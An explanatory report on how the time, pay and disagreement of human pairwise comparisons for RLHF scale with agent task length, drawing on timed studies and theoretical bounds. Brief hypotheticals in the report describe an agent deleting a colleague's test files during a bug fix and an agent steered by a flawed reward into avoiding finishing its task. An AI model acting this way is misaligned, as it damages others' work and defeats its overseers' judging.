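# How the cost of human comparison grows with the length of agent tasks

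## What a human comparison is and what it costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. The usual judgment is a comparison, in which one person looks at two outputs for the same task and says which is better. Early work used short outputs, such as summaries of a few dozen words. Many AI systems now work as agents, which take many steps, such as running programs or searching the web, and deliver a report, a spreadsheet or a working program after minutes, hours or days. Comparing two of these takes far more reading, and the reader may need professional training. This report is about how fast the time, error and disagreement in such comparisons grow as the work gets longer.

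*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic form of the procedure. Paid labelers at OpenAI read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. The team used 64,832 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores a summary of a post, with higher scores for summaries that people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. This last stage ran for a million episodes, each producing one summary, which was too many for any human team to judge.

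The link between verdicts and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores s_A and s_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. The chance that they prefer the higher-scored output is 73% when the gap is one point and 88% when it is two. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

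Developers also use comparisons to rank finished systems. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere does this. Annotators see a prompt and two answers in random order, then choose one of five verdicts, ranging from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. A system's win rate is its wins plus half its ties, divided by the total number of verdicts. Each evaluation uses 800 samples and about 65 annotators. To rank many systems, developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, as *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) does for synthetic speech in Indian languages.

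### Why people compare instead of giving scores

People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert annotators rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and one gave the extreme scores 10% of the time while another gave them 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require a scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.

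The broadest test comes from an older paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). It reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each, who either estimated a quantity directly or said which of two items had more of it. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17%, against 46% when the researchers derived the order from workers' numerical guesses. For advertising taglines, the difference was much smaller, at 29% against 31%. Comparing was also faster in every experiment, but workers who saw items in pairs gave only one answer per pair, so some of the time difference may reflect fewer answers.

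A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a score can give more, and it requires the judge to read two things. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions fit images. Agreement rose from 85% with scores to 90% when people compared two captions for the same image, but a comparison took 9.5 seconds, only slightly less than the 10.2 seconds for a score. The researchers attribute the small difference to the extra reading. They cite a related experiment on paintings, in which comparing cut the time from 27 seconds to 10. Comparison seems to save time on deciding, so the relative saving should shrink as outputs get longer and reading takes up more of the total time.

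### Three lengths that come apart

"A long task" can mean three things. From here on, task length means the time a skilled person would need to do the work. Running time is how long the agent takes. The length of the record is the amount of text in all the steps, tool calls and results of the agent's run. The deliverable is the finished product without those steps, and its size is separate from the length of the record.

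Suppose one agent fixes a bug and another builds an application over two days. The figures below are invented, except for 36,000 tokens, which is the median record length in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026). Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

| | Bug fix | Application | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1 hour | 160 hours | 160 |
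| Running time | 10 minutes | 48 hours | 288 |
| Record | 36,000 tokens | 4 million tokens | 111 |
| Deliverable | 12 changed lines | 15,000 lines of code | 1,250 |

At 250 words a minute, which is fast for program logs, a person would need about 108 minutes to read the record of the bug fix and 200 hours to read the record of the application. In both cases, a skilled person could do the job itself in less time. Checking only the twelve changed lines, however, takes a few minutes.

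Human time and agent time also differ in real measurements. The research organization METR publishes "time horizons", the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. People often misread these as the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length by human expert time, and adds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are also uncertain. METR's experts start each task without prior context, so someone who knew the code would be quicker, and METR (2026) notes that most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempt.

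The record does not grow in proportion to task length either. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents operating a desktop computer, takes a person about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as in the earlier version of the test. The average number of agent steps rose only about tenfold, from roughly 30 to 318. On identical tasks, the length of the record depends heavily on the agent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 100 programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and 36 minutes, Gemini 3.8 Flash 166 steps and 40 minutes, and Qwen 3.8 Max 137 steps and 100 minutes. More steps did not mean better work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

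Wang and colleagues also dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters from their study, reasoning that no human or model reads that much in one pass. That length is about 50,000 tokens, not far above the median for a coding agent and below the average of 79,000 in *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 research runs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger case, in which sixteen agents at Anthropic worked for two weeks and produced 100,000 lines of code and 140 million tokens of output. Reading that output at 250 words a minute would take a person about three and a half working years.

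### What the judge has to decide

Which length matters depends on the question. Suppose two agents attempt the bug fix. The first writes the neater change but deletes a colleague's test files along the way. The second works carefully but writes a clumsy change. A judge who sees only the deliverables prefers the first agent, while a judge who reads the runs prefers the second. A judge who tries the program may find that neither agent fixed the bug.

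Asking which deliverable is better comes closest to the original comparison of summaries, and professionals answered this question in GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from many occupations. Asking which run was better conducted requires the judge to read the record of each run. In *RideWay* (2026), for example, judges are told that two customer-service agents both succeeded and say only which took fewer needless detours. A separate audit covers correctness. Asking whether the task was done is not a comparison, since both outputs can fail, but it can still require a close look at what happened. *AgentHorizon* (2026) pairs computer tasks so similar that an agent told to do one could do the other, through a misunderstanding, a harmful side effect or a critical mistake. A judge who checks only that the result looks plausible would pass such a run.

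### The cost identity

The cost of a set of comparisons is

total cost = n × m × w × t, where t = c + 2r.

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number of judges per pair, w is the hourly pay, and t is the time one judge spends on one pair. That time depends on c, the time to understand the task, and r, the time to take in one output, including any checking. The formula leaves out the cost of recruiting and training judges and of the computing that produces the outputs. For Carlini's compiler, the computing cost nearly $20,000.

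Christiano and colleagues had judges compare video clips one or two seconds long. They estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. With one judge per pair, the time per comparison, t, is about 3.6 seconds.

Suppose the programmer judging the bug fix earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to understand the problem and five to check each of the two changes. Then t is 20 minutes and one verdict costs $20. If the programmer instead judges which run was better conducted and reads both records in full, r rises to 108 minutes, t to 226 minutes and the cost to $226. The review ratio, which is judging time divided by task length, is a third in the first case and nearly four in the second.

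Every term could rise with task length. The reading time r is the most obvious, though it depends on how much the judge must inspect. The time c may rise because a long task has more background, and the length of the written request is a poor guide to how much. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median request is 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines in a codebase the judge might not know. Pay rises when the work needs an expert. The number of judges rises if single verdicts become less reliable. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per pair. On a subset with three labels per pair, the majority verdict agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label, at triple the price. Finally, n rises if the reward model learns less from each verdict.

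The cost per pair is the judging time multiplied by the pay rate and the number of judges, so moderate increases in each can together raise it a lot. If judging time grows tenfold, the pay rate triples and the number of judges doubles, the cost per pair grows sixtyfold.

### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs and each prefer output A in 60 of them. They both choose A in 45 cases and both choose B in 25, so the agreement rate is 70%. Some of that is luck. Judges who picked at random, but still chose A 60% of the time, would agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

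kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Correcting for chance matters most when verdicts are lopsided. If each judge chooses A in 90 of 100 cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.

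The treatment of ties can also change agreement figures. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports kappas between 0.63 and 0.66 for agreement between native speakers and an automated judge, an AI model that compares outputs in place of a person. In cases that neither called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

Judge accuracy is the probability that a judge picks the better output, when one is in fact better. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, so judges can be fairly accurate even when their agreement is modest. High agreement between inaccurate judges is more worrying for long work. If both judges skim and favor the more polished report, they may agree nearly always, including when they are wrong.

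How often annotators agree also depends on what they are asked. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026) read failed agent runs and marked where each had gone wrong. Pairs given the same records agreed on the responsible role 66% of the time, but on the step only 40% of the time.

The effect of length is hard to estimate from published figures because the studies also differ in other ways. A verdict on a chat reply took 56 to 57 seconds on average in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026). In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), preference pairs took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes, at 10 to 70 cents each. Choosing between two long answers took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), but that study used deliberately difficult questions. The judges were also different people, and the researchers cleaned the timings in different ways. Most of the evidence on agent work has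 the same weakness. It compares studies that differ in judges, subject and question as well as length, and almost no experiment varies task length alone.

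## What theory says about length and the value of a comparison

To apply the Bradley–Terry model to agent runs, researchers usually assume that the score of a run is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R(A) = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The reward r is what a step adds to the quality of the run, and it is negative if the step does harm. Nobody observes these rewards, so a reward model has to infer them from human comparisons of whole runs before training can encourage good steps and discourage bad ones. In a longer run, the credit has to be divided among more steps, and the total rewards of the two runs being compared may also be further apart.

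### Finding the step that mattered

Suppose two agents each take 100 steps and do equally good work, except that the second makes one serious mistake. A judge prefers the first run. The formula uses only each run's total, so the verdict is equally consistent with a mistake at step 3 or at step 80. Identifying one step among 100 takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. A verdict gives at most one bit, so even a perfect judge would have to compare at least seven pairs. For 318 steps, the average in OSWorld 2.0, the minimum is nine. The minimum grows slowly with the number of steps, but it assumes that only one step matters and that every comparison rules out half of the remaining candidates.

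Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a more general bound. They considered a fixed collection of n runs, each with a numerical score for the whole run, and showed that the error from using a learned reward model is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a run. C measures coverage, which is the largest factor by which a new agent takes some action in some situation more often than the agent that produced the data. If the range of total scores stays the same, n must grow as H³ to keep the error constant, so runs twice as long need up to eight times as much data. Many researchers had expected exponential growth.

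The proof relies on situations that recur. If many runs reach the same situation by different routes and leave it in different ways, a reward model's errors before and after that point cannot cancel in every combination, so a model that gets the totals right must be nearly right about the parts. But a language-model agent rarely returns to the same situation, because its situation includes everything it has read and written so far. Jia and colleagues note this problem for a training method that treats each token as a step. Coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole runs, which can worsen exponentially with length. Their result is therefore more reassuring for robots and simple games than for an agent with a 36,000-token record.

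It also applies to data already collected. When the agent has to explore as it learns, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental gap between feedback on whole runs and feedback on each step. It is less clear how many more comparisons a longer task necessarily requires. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives a minimum of order SA/ε² comparisons for S situations, A actions and a target error of ε. That minimum does not include the task length H, but the paper's own algorithm may need H² times as many comparisons.

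### Easy verdicts that reveal little

Long runs can also make verdicts too easy. Suppose many judges independently compare the same two runs, and the aim is to learn how much better one is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of verdicts needed for a standard error of half a point depends heavily on the true gap:

| Gap in total reward | Chance of preferring the better run | Verdicts needed |
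|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

With a gap of ten, about one judge in 22,000 prefers the worse run, so a few hundred unanimous verdicts cannot distinguish a gap of ten from a gap of twenty.

How much better one outcome is than another matters when an agent has to take risks. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action with an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth more than 10. But judges who never make mistakes would rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so their rankings can't determine which action the agent should take. In this model, the size of a difference can be inferred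 only from how often judges disagree.

If one agent is better by 0.1 points at every step, the gap between their totals is 1 point after ten steps and 10 points after a hundred. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons in its guarantee can grow exponentially with the largest possible total reward. When most steps carry a reward, that total grows in proportion to length. Jia and colleagues find a similar dependence for comparisons of whole runs. In their bound, raising the maximum total from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 218, while doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight.

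The difficulty comes from reducing a total over many steps to a yes or no. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), the learner gets feedback on m equal segments of a single run. The judge rates each segment instead of comparing two runs, but the same S-shaped curve turns rewards into answers. With yes-or-no answers, the reward lost during learning depends on exp(H × r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps and r_max is the largest reward for one step. For 24 steps and a maximum of 1, that factor is about 163,000 for one segment, 20 for four and 1.6 for twenty-four. The paper proves upper and lower bounds that both have this dependence. When the learner gets numerical totals, the number of segments hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found the same contrast in simulations with one to twenty-four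 segments. It also found that segments of equal length work best, because most of the harm to learning comes from the longest segments.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by choosing better pairs. A model paired with a much weaker opponent wins nearly every time, even when its own output is far from the best possible. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model for a while, make the result the new opponent and repeat this about R_max times, where R_max is the range of possible rewards. Each round improves on the last opponent by at least a fixed amount, so the number of comparisons in their guarantee grows as R_max⁷ instead of exponentially. The guarantee assumes that verdict probabilities are linear in a known set of features, that the true reward function is among the candidates and that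 the best model stays reasonably close to the starting one.

A seventh power still grows steeply. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21. The gain was small when Chen and colleagues tested the method on chat answers, using a preference model in place of human judges. After three rounds, their method had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a standard method.

For agent work, the value of a comparison depends heavily on whether the range of total rewards grows with length. If each step gives a 0.1 advantage to one of two agents at random, the typical gap after a hundred steps is about 1, compared with 10 if the same agent gains every time. A judge who rates only the deliverable may also use the same scale for a one-hour task and a one-week task. The Bradley–Terry model measures reward in units of the judge's noise, so if judges get noisier as runs get longer,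 the gap in those units can stay the same or shrink. Verdicts on long work could then be uninformative for the opposite reason, because judges often pick the worse output.

### Turning disagreement into cost

If judges all have the same accuracy q and make independent mistakes, their accuracy follows from their agreement rate:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)², so q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If each output is equally likely to be better before the comparison, there is one bit of uncertainty. A verdict leaves H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of that uncertainty, so it provides 1 − H(q) bits of information about which output is better. (H here is entropy, not the number of steps.) This figure excludes any information about how much better that output is.

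In Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries, single labels matched the researchers' verdicts 72% of the time. If labelers and researchers were equally accurate, each was right about 83% of the time. The last column below gives the number of comparisons needed for the same total information, relative to the number needed at 83% accuracy.

| Agreement rate | Judge accuracy | Bits per verdict | Comparisons needed |
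|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 72% | 83% | 0.35 | 1 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 55% | 66% | 0.07 | 4.7 |

Below about 80% agreement, the information from each comparison is nearly proportional to how far agreement exceeds 50%. A fall from 60% to 55% therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed.

Adding judges is an expensive way to offset lower accuracy. If judges are right 72% of the time, a majority of three is right 81% of the time, which is still slightly worse than one judge at 83%. Assigning judges to different pairs is usually more efficient. With judges at 83%, the majority verdict of three judges on one pair carries 0.61 bits of information, while one verdict on each of three pairs carries 1.04 bits in total. This calculation ignores the cost of producing the extra outputs, which is negligible for summaries but not for a two-week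 agent run.

The conversion fails when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that a polished presentation fools every judge in a fifth of pairs, and that each judge is independently right 90% of the time in the rest. Two judges would then agree on 86% of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 92%. Their real accuracy would be 72%, and buying more verdicts would not correct the judges' shared errors.

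Differences of taste cause the opposite problem. If 60% of judges want a short report and 40% want a thorough one, any two will often disagree, even though each knows what they want. Collecting more verdicts would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't reveal a correct answer. Ties distort the figure too. When two outputs are equally good and judges have to choose, they disagree half the time, even though nobody is wrong.

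### Cutting runs into segments

If whole runs are hard to compare, people could compare segments of them. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives a method for training an agent on such comparisons and analyzes how long the segments should be. A judge with time to view N steps can compare N/(2L) pairs of L-step segments. Shorter segments give more comparisons, but the judge has to guess more about what would have happened next. Someone who sees an agent open a file and delete a function may not know whether this is the start of a good repair.

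Their bound on the error in estimating how well the agent performs has a term for each problem:

error ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and ν is the judge's largest possible error about what follows the segment. As L increases, the first term grows because there are fewer samples, and the second shrinks because the uncertain future starts later and counts for less. The table uses invented values: γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, N = 100,000 and ν = 20, on a scale where the best possible performance is 100.

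| Steps per segment | Pairs | Sampling error | Judging error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 230 | 217 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

The best length here is about 230 steps. With ten times the viewing budget, it rises to about 370. Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with segments of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, and also found that the best segments were longer when the budget was larger.

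They also compared segments with whole runs in three robot simulations, keeping the number of viewed steps equal. As the runs got longer, their method held steady or improved, while most methods that used whole runs got worse in at least one simulation. The result was similar for a language model trained to avoid toxic text. With longer texts, comparing sentences made training faster, while comparing whole texts made it slower.

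Human judges would probably gain less from comparing segments. The simulated judge in the robot tests scored what came after a segment from the actual rest of the run, which a person shown only the segment would not have seen. The researchers also drew 50 simulated verdicts for every pair, or 4.5 million over 100 rounds of training with runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50. The value of one edit to a program may also depend on work that comes much later, whereas a reader can recognize a toxic sentence on its own.

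Knox and colleagues found seemingly the opposite. They simulated preferences in 30 small delivery tasks on a grid, with segments of 1 to 20 steps and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. When the simulated judges preferred the segment with the larger sum of rewards, longer segments led to better learning. The rank correlation between segment length and performance was 0.80 for judges without noise and 0.51 for noisy ones. The researchers suggest that longer segments make it harder to assign credit but cover more combinations of events.

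The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Knox and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and did not count the extra viewing, though a judge viewed twenty times as much in the longest segments as in the shortest. Assmus and colleagues fixed the number of steps viewed. Neither measure quite matches a human judge's time, which includes both reading the records and understanding the task. Splitting the records into segments shortens each judgment but can lengthen a full review, because every judge has to understand the task. In the bug-fix example, a judge who read both full records spent 216 minutes reading and ten minutes understanding the task, or 226 minutes in total. If ten judges each compared a tenth of the records, each would need about 32 minutes, but together they would need 316.

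A segment can also end before the outcome that matters. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding toward a brick wall and another that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. If the first segment ends before the impact, it has the higher sum of rewards, yet most people would prefer the second. The researchers propose that people instead judge regret, or how far each decision fell short of the best one available. In their experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. Under the regret model, longer segments had little or no effect on learning in the simulations. But judges must be able to recognize the best decision, which is hard in unfamiliar work.

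Using segments of equal length causes another problem if judges do compare them by total reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step leaves all the verdicts unchanged, so we can't tell from them whether an extra step should raise or lower the total. An agent trained on a reward that wrongly favors extra steps might avoid finishing its task.

### Preferences that fit no score

Some preferences cannot come from any scoring of outputs. Suppose judges prefer whichever of two reports is better on at least two of three criteria:

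| | Accuracy | Cost | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | best | middle | worst |
| Report B | middle | worst | best |
| Report C | worst | best | middle |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Cycles can occur even when each judge has a consistent ranking, if a majority vote decides each comparison. Longer work gives judges more criteria to weigh, so cycles could become more common, though nobody seems to have measured this for agent work.

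Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues study training without a score in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026). In their model, the Markov decision contest, the aim is to find an agent that no other agent beats on average. They prove that the best agent needs no memory of earlier steps if it can see the current situation in full, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. They also give an algorithm whose error shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds. These results concern computation once the preferences are known, and do not bound the number of human verdicts needed to learn them.

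The paper also says that earlier methods of this kind are inefficient over long runs, but its evidence for this is experimental. In 13 simulated control tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long, the researchers compared versions of their algorithm with an earlier method that receives one signal at the end of a run and spreads it evenly over all the steps. One version learned significantly faster in nine tasks and slower in one. In most tasks, performance fell as they averaged the signal over more steps. This fits the argument about finding the step that mattered. However, the better method needs preferences between individual moments of different runs, and a person would have to give far more of these or train a model to predict them.

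### The missing price of a verdict

These papers count comparisons, viewed steps or rounds of training, and usually ignore the judge's time. Assmus and colleagues come closest to including it by limiting the number of steps a judge can view, but they leave out the time needed to understand the task. None of the bounds accounts for the higher pay of experts or for a judge's accuracy falling as they read more.

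For a single judge, a simple way to include time and accuracy is

cost per bit = w × t / (1 − H(q)),

where w is hourly pay and t is the time for one comparison. Suppose a judge earns $60 an hour, needs 20 minutes for a short task and has an agreement rate of 72% with other judges. Each bit then costs about $58. If a longer task takes 200 minutes to judge and agreement falls to 60%, a bit costs about $1,340, or 23 times as much. Counting only the number of verdicts would show a 2.3-fold increase.

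## Timed comparisons of video clips, summaries and books

To estimate the cost of a human comparison, we need to know how judging time and agreement change with the length of the material. Several of the most detailed timings come from studies published between 2017 and 2021. The AI models in those studies are obsolete, but the timings are still useful because people don't read any faster now.

### Video clips

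Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. People took three to five seconds on average to compare each pair. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

They also tried other clip lengths. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The paper doesn't give these times, so the numbers in this example are invented. If understanding the scene takes 2 seconds and each second of clip length adds 1.5 seconds, a pair of 1.5-second clips takes about 4 seconds to judge and a pair of 15-second clips about 25. Judging clips that are ten times as long therefore takes only about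 six times as long. In the identity t = c + 2r, c is the fixed 2 seconds and 2r is the part that grows with clip length.

The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest clips for which judging time was already growing linearly with length. With shorter clips, the model would have learned less from each comparison, and people would have spent the fixed part of the judging time more often. People compared single frames only slightly faster than clips, but matching the results would have taken many more comparisons. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

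The instructions also shortened the judging by limiting it to what happened in the clip, regardless of how the agent had got into its situation. For the Atari games, people first played for five minutes, which adds only 0.3 seconds to each comparison when spread over a thousand. A judge of agent work often faces a new task with each pair and has to spend time understanding it.

Short clips did not guarantee good judgments. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were confusing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would make about 5% of answers wrong even when one clip is obviously better. In most of the robot tasks, human answers were 50% to 100% as useful as error-free simulated ones.

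### Short summaries and sourced answers

The 72% agreement between labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries is an average over easy and hard pairs. Labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest pairs, and about 85% when the most proficient judged the easiest. Hard pairs were two summaries from the same trained model, while easy pairs matched a weaker model's summary with one by the person who wrote the post. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on hard pairs and 80% on easy ones, so carelessness among labelers was not the main cause of disagreement. All of these summaries were at most a few dozen words long, so agreement varied by 15 points or more with hardly any change in length.

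For example, labelers disagreed about two summaries of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. They had all read everything but weighed accuracy against coverage differently.

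Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers by only five points. Discussion seems to have raised agreement much more, since the researchers agreed with each other in about 95% of the cases they had talked over. However, people who discuss a case may agree because one persuaded the other, and their verdict may still be wrong. Discussion also takes the time of at least two judges, and the paper doesn't report how long the discussions took.

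Stiennon and colleagues don't report the time per comparison, but they say the training data took thousands of labeler hours. If the total was two thousand hours, the 64,832 comparisons took nearly two minutes each on average. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained a language model to search the web and write a paragraph-length answer with quoted references. Judges read each answer and its references, considered how trustworthy the references were and whether they supported the claims, and chose the better answer. A comparison took about ten minutes, so the roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours.

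Despite the longer task, labelers agreed 73% of the time, almost exactly as often as on Reddit summaries. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one labeler chose a tie and the other had a preference, while Stiennon and colleagues left ties out. It also helped that labelers didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective, and that they saw only the passages the model had quoted, not the record of up to 100 browsing actions that had produced them.

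### Reading a whole book

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) covers the widest range of lengths in a single project. The team, also at OpenAI, trained a model to summarize books, mostly fiction, by splitting each one into passages of around 600 tokens, with an average of about 200 passages per book. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, or 4 minutes in total. Reading a passage and writing a summary of it took them 6.5 minutes.

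Since reading took up more than half the time, Wu and colleagues usually asked for three comparisons per passage. Spreading the 2.5 minutes of reading over three comparisons should bring each to about 2.3 minutes, but the measured average was 1.8 minutes. The researchers suggest that this is because labelers usually compared all the pairs among three summaries. They had to read only three summaries instead of six, and the first two verdicts sometimes determine the third, since a consistent judge who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

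The same method would save time on agent work. In the bug-fix example from the first section, the programmer needed ten minutes to understand the problem and five to check each change, so one comparison took 20 minutes. With three changes to the same program, the programmer would spend 25 minutes and could give three verdicts, or one every 8.3 minutes. However, three verdicts on the same task would give the reward model less information about other tasks than verdicts on three different bugs.

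Sharing one reading across many comparisons matters far more for a whole book. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read one, while comparing two short summaries of it might take five minutes. A single comparison would take more than 12 hours, but if a labeler made a hundred after one reading, each would take about 12 minutes, including its share of the reading time.

The two reading times also provide a rough test of whether reading time grows linearly with length. If a book is 200 passages and each takes 2.5 minutes, the whole book should take 8.3 hours. The measured time was at least 12 hours, or 44% more. Over a 200-fold increase in length, this departure from linearity is small, equivalent to time growing as length to the power 1.07.

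Several things could explain the extra hours. The timed passages came from the beginnings of books, and labelers often did them one after another with the story fresh in their minds. People reading a whole book have to remember characters and events for much longer, and these readers also knew they would have to write a summary. The books may also have been different, so the 44% could partly reflect longer books. The exponent is not a law, but the figures make it unlikely that reading time grows with, say, the square of the length.

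Agreement between labelers remained high. For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated summaries from several models on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed on which model-written summary was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for labelers judging Reddit summaries. But the models differed in size and training, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. The summaries were also short even though the books were long, with a limit of 384 tokens, or fewer than 300 words.

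### Judging a book in parts

Wu and colleagues avoided the 12 hours of reading during training by breaking the task down. The model first summarized each passage. It then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until it had one summary of the whole book, usually after four rounds. Labelers could compare two outputs at any step, and had to read only the text summarized in that step.

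This made a summary of a whole book take over 50 times as long to collect as a single judgment or summary within the tree. The researchers estimated that the time spent on 100,000 comparisons and written examples would have covered at most 2,000 books read in full. Training the model only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them worked about as well as training it on the whole tree.

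Decomposition saves time because judges compare only a sample of the parts. Checking every part would take longer than reading the book. At 4 minutes per comparison, one comparison for each of 200 passages would take more than 13 hours, not counting comparisons at the higher levels. Decomposition suits training, where a model can learn a general skill from a sample of verdicts. It helps much less when a judge has to decide whether one long piece of work is sound.

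Errors also built up from one level to the next. If each round keeps an important detail 80% of the time, only 41% of those details survive four rounds, though a judge at any single level would see fairly good work. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that summaries of full books scored significantly lower than the outputs of any single step. The best model's summaries received 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time, and on average they were clearly worse than those written by people. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned the presidency.

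Judges could not catch these errors because they assessed each summary only against its immediate input. If an earlier summary had invented an event, a later summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Poor inputs also made judging harder. Labelers agreed less often when they found the text being summarized less coherent. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original book when something looked confusing. They decided against it partly because the models of the time could not take in enough text, and partly because consulting the book would have made the labelers' task harder.

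Some errors occur because a passage lacks necessary context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model received only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other details, such as resentment that builds gradually over hundreds of pages, never appear in any one passage. Similarly, in agent work, a shortcut in the first hour of a programming task can look harmless until a later step depends on it.

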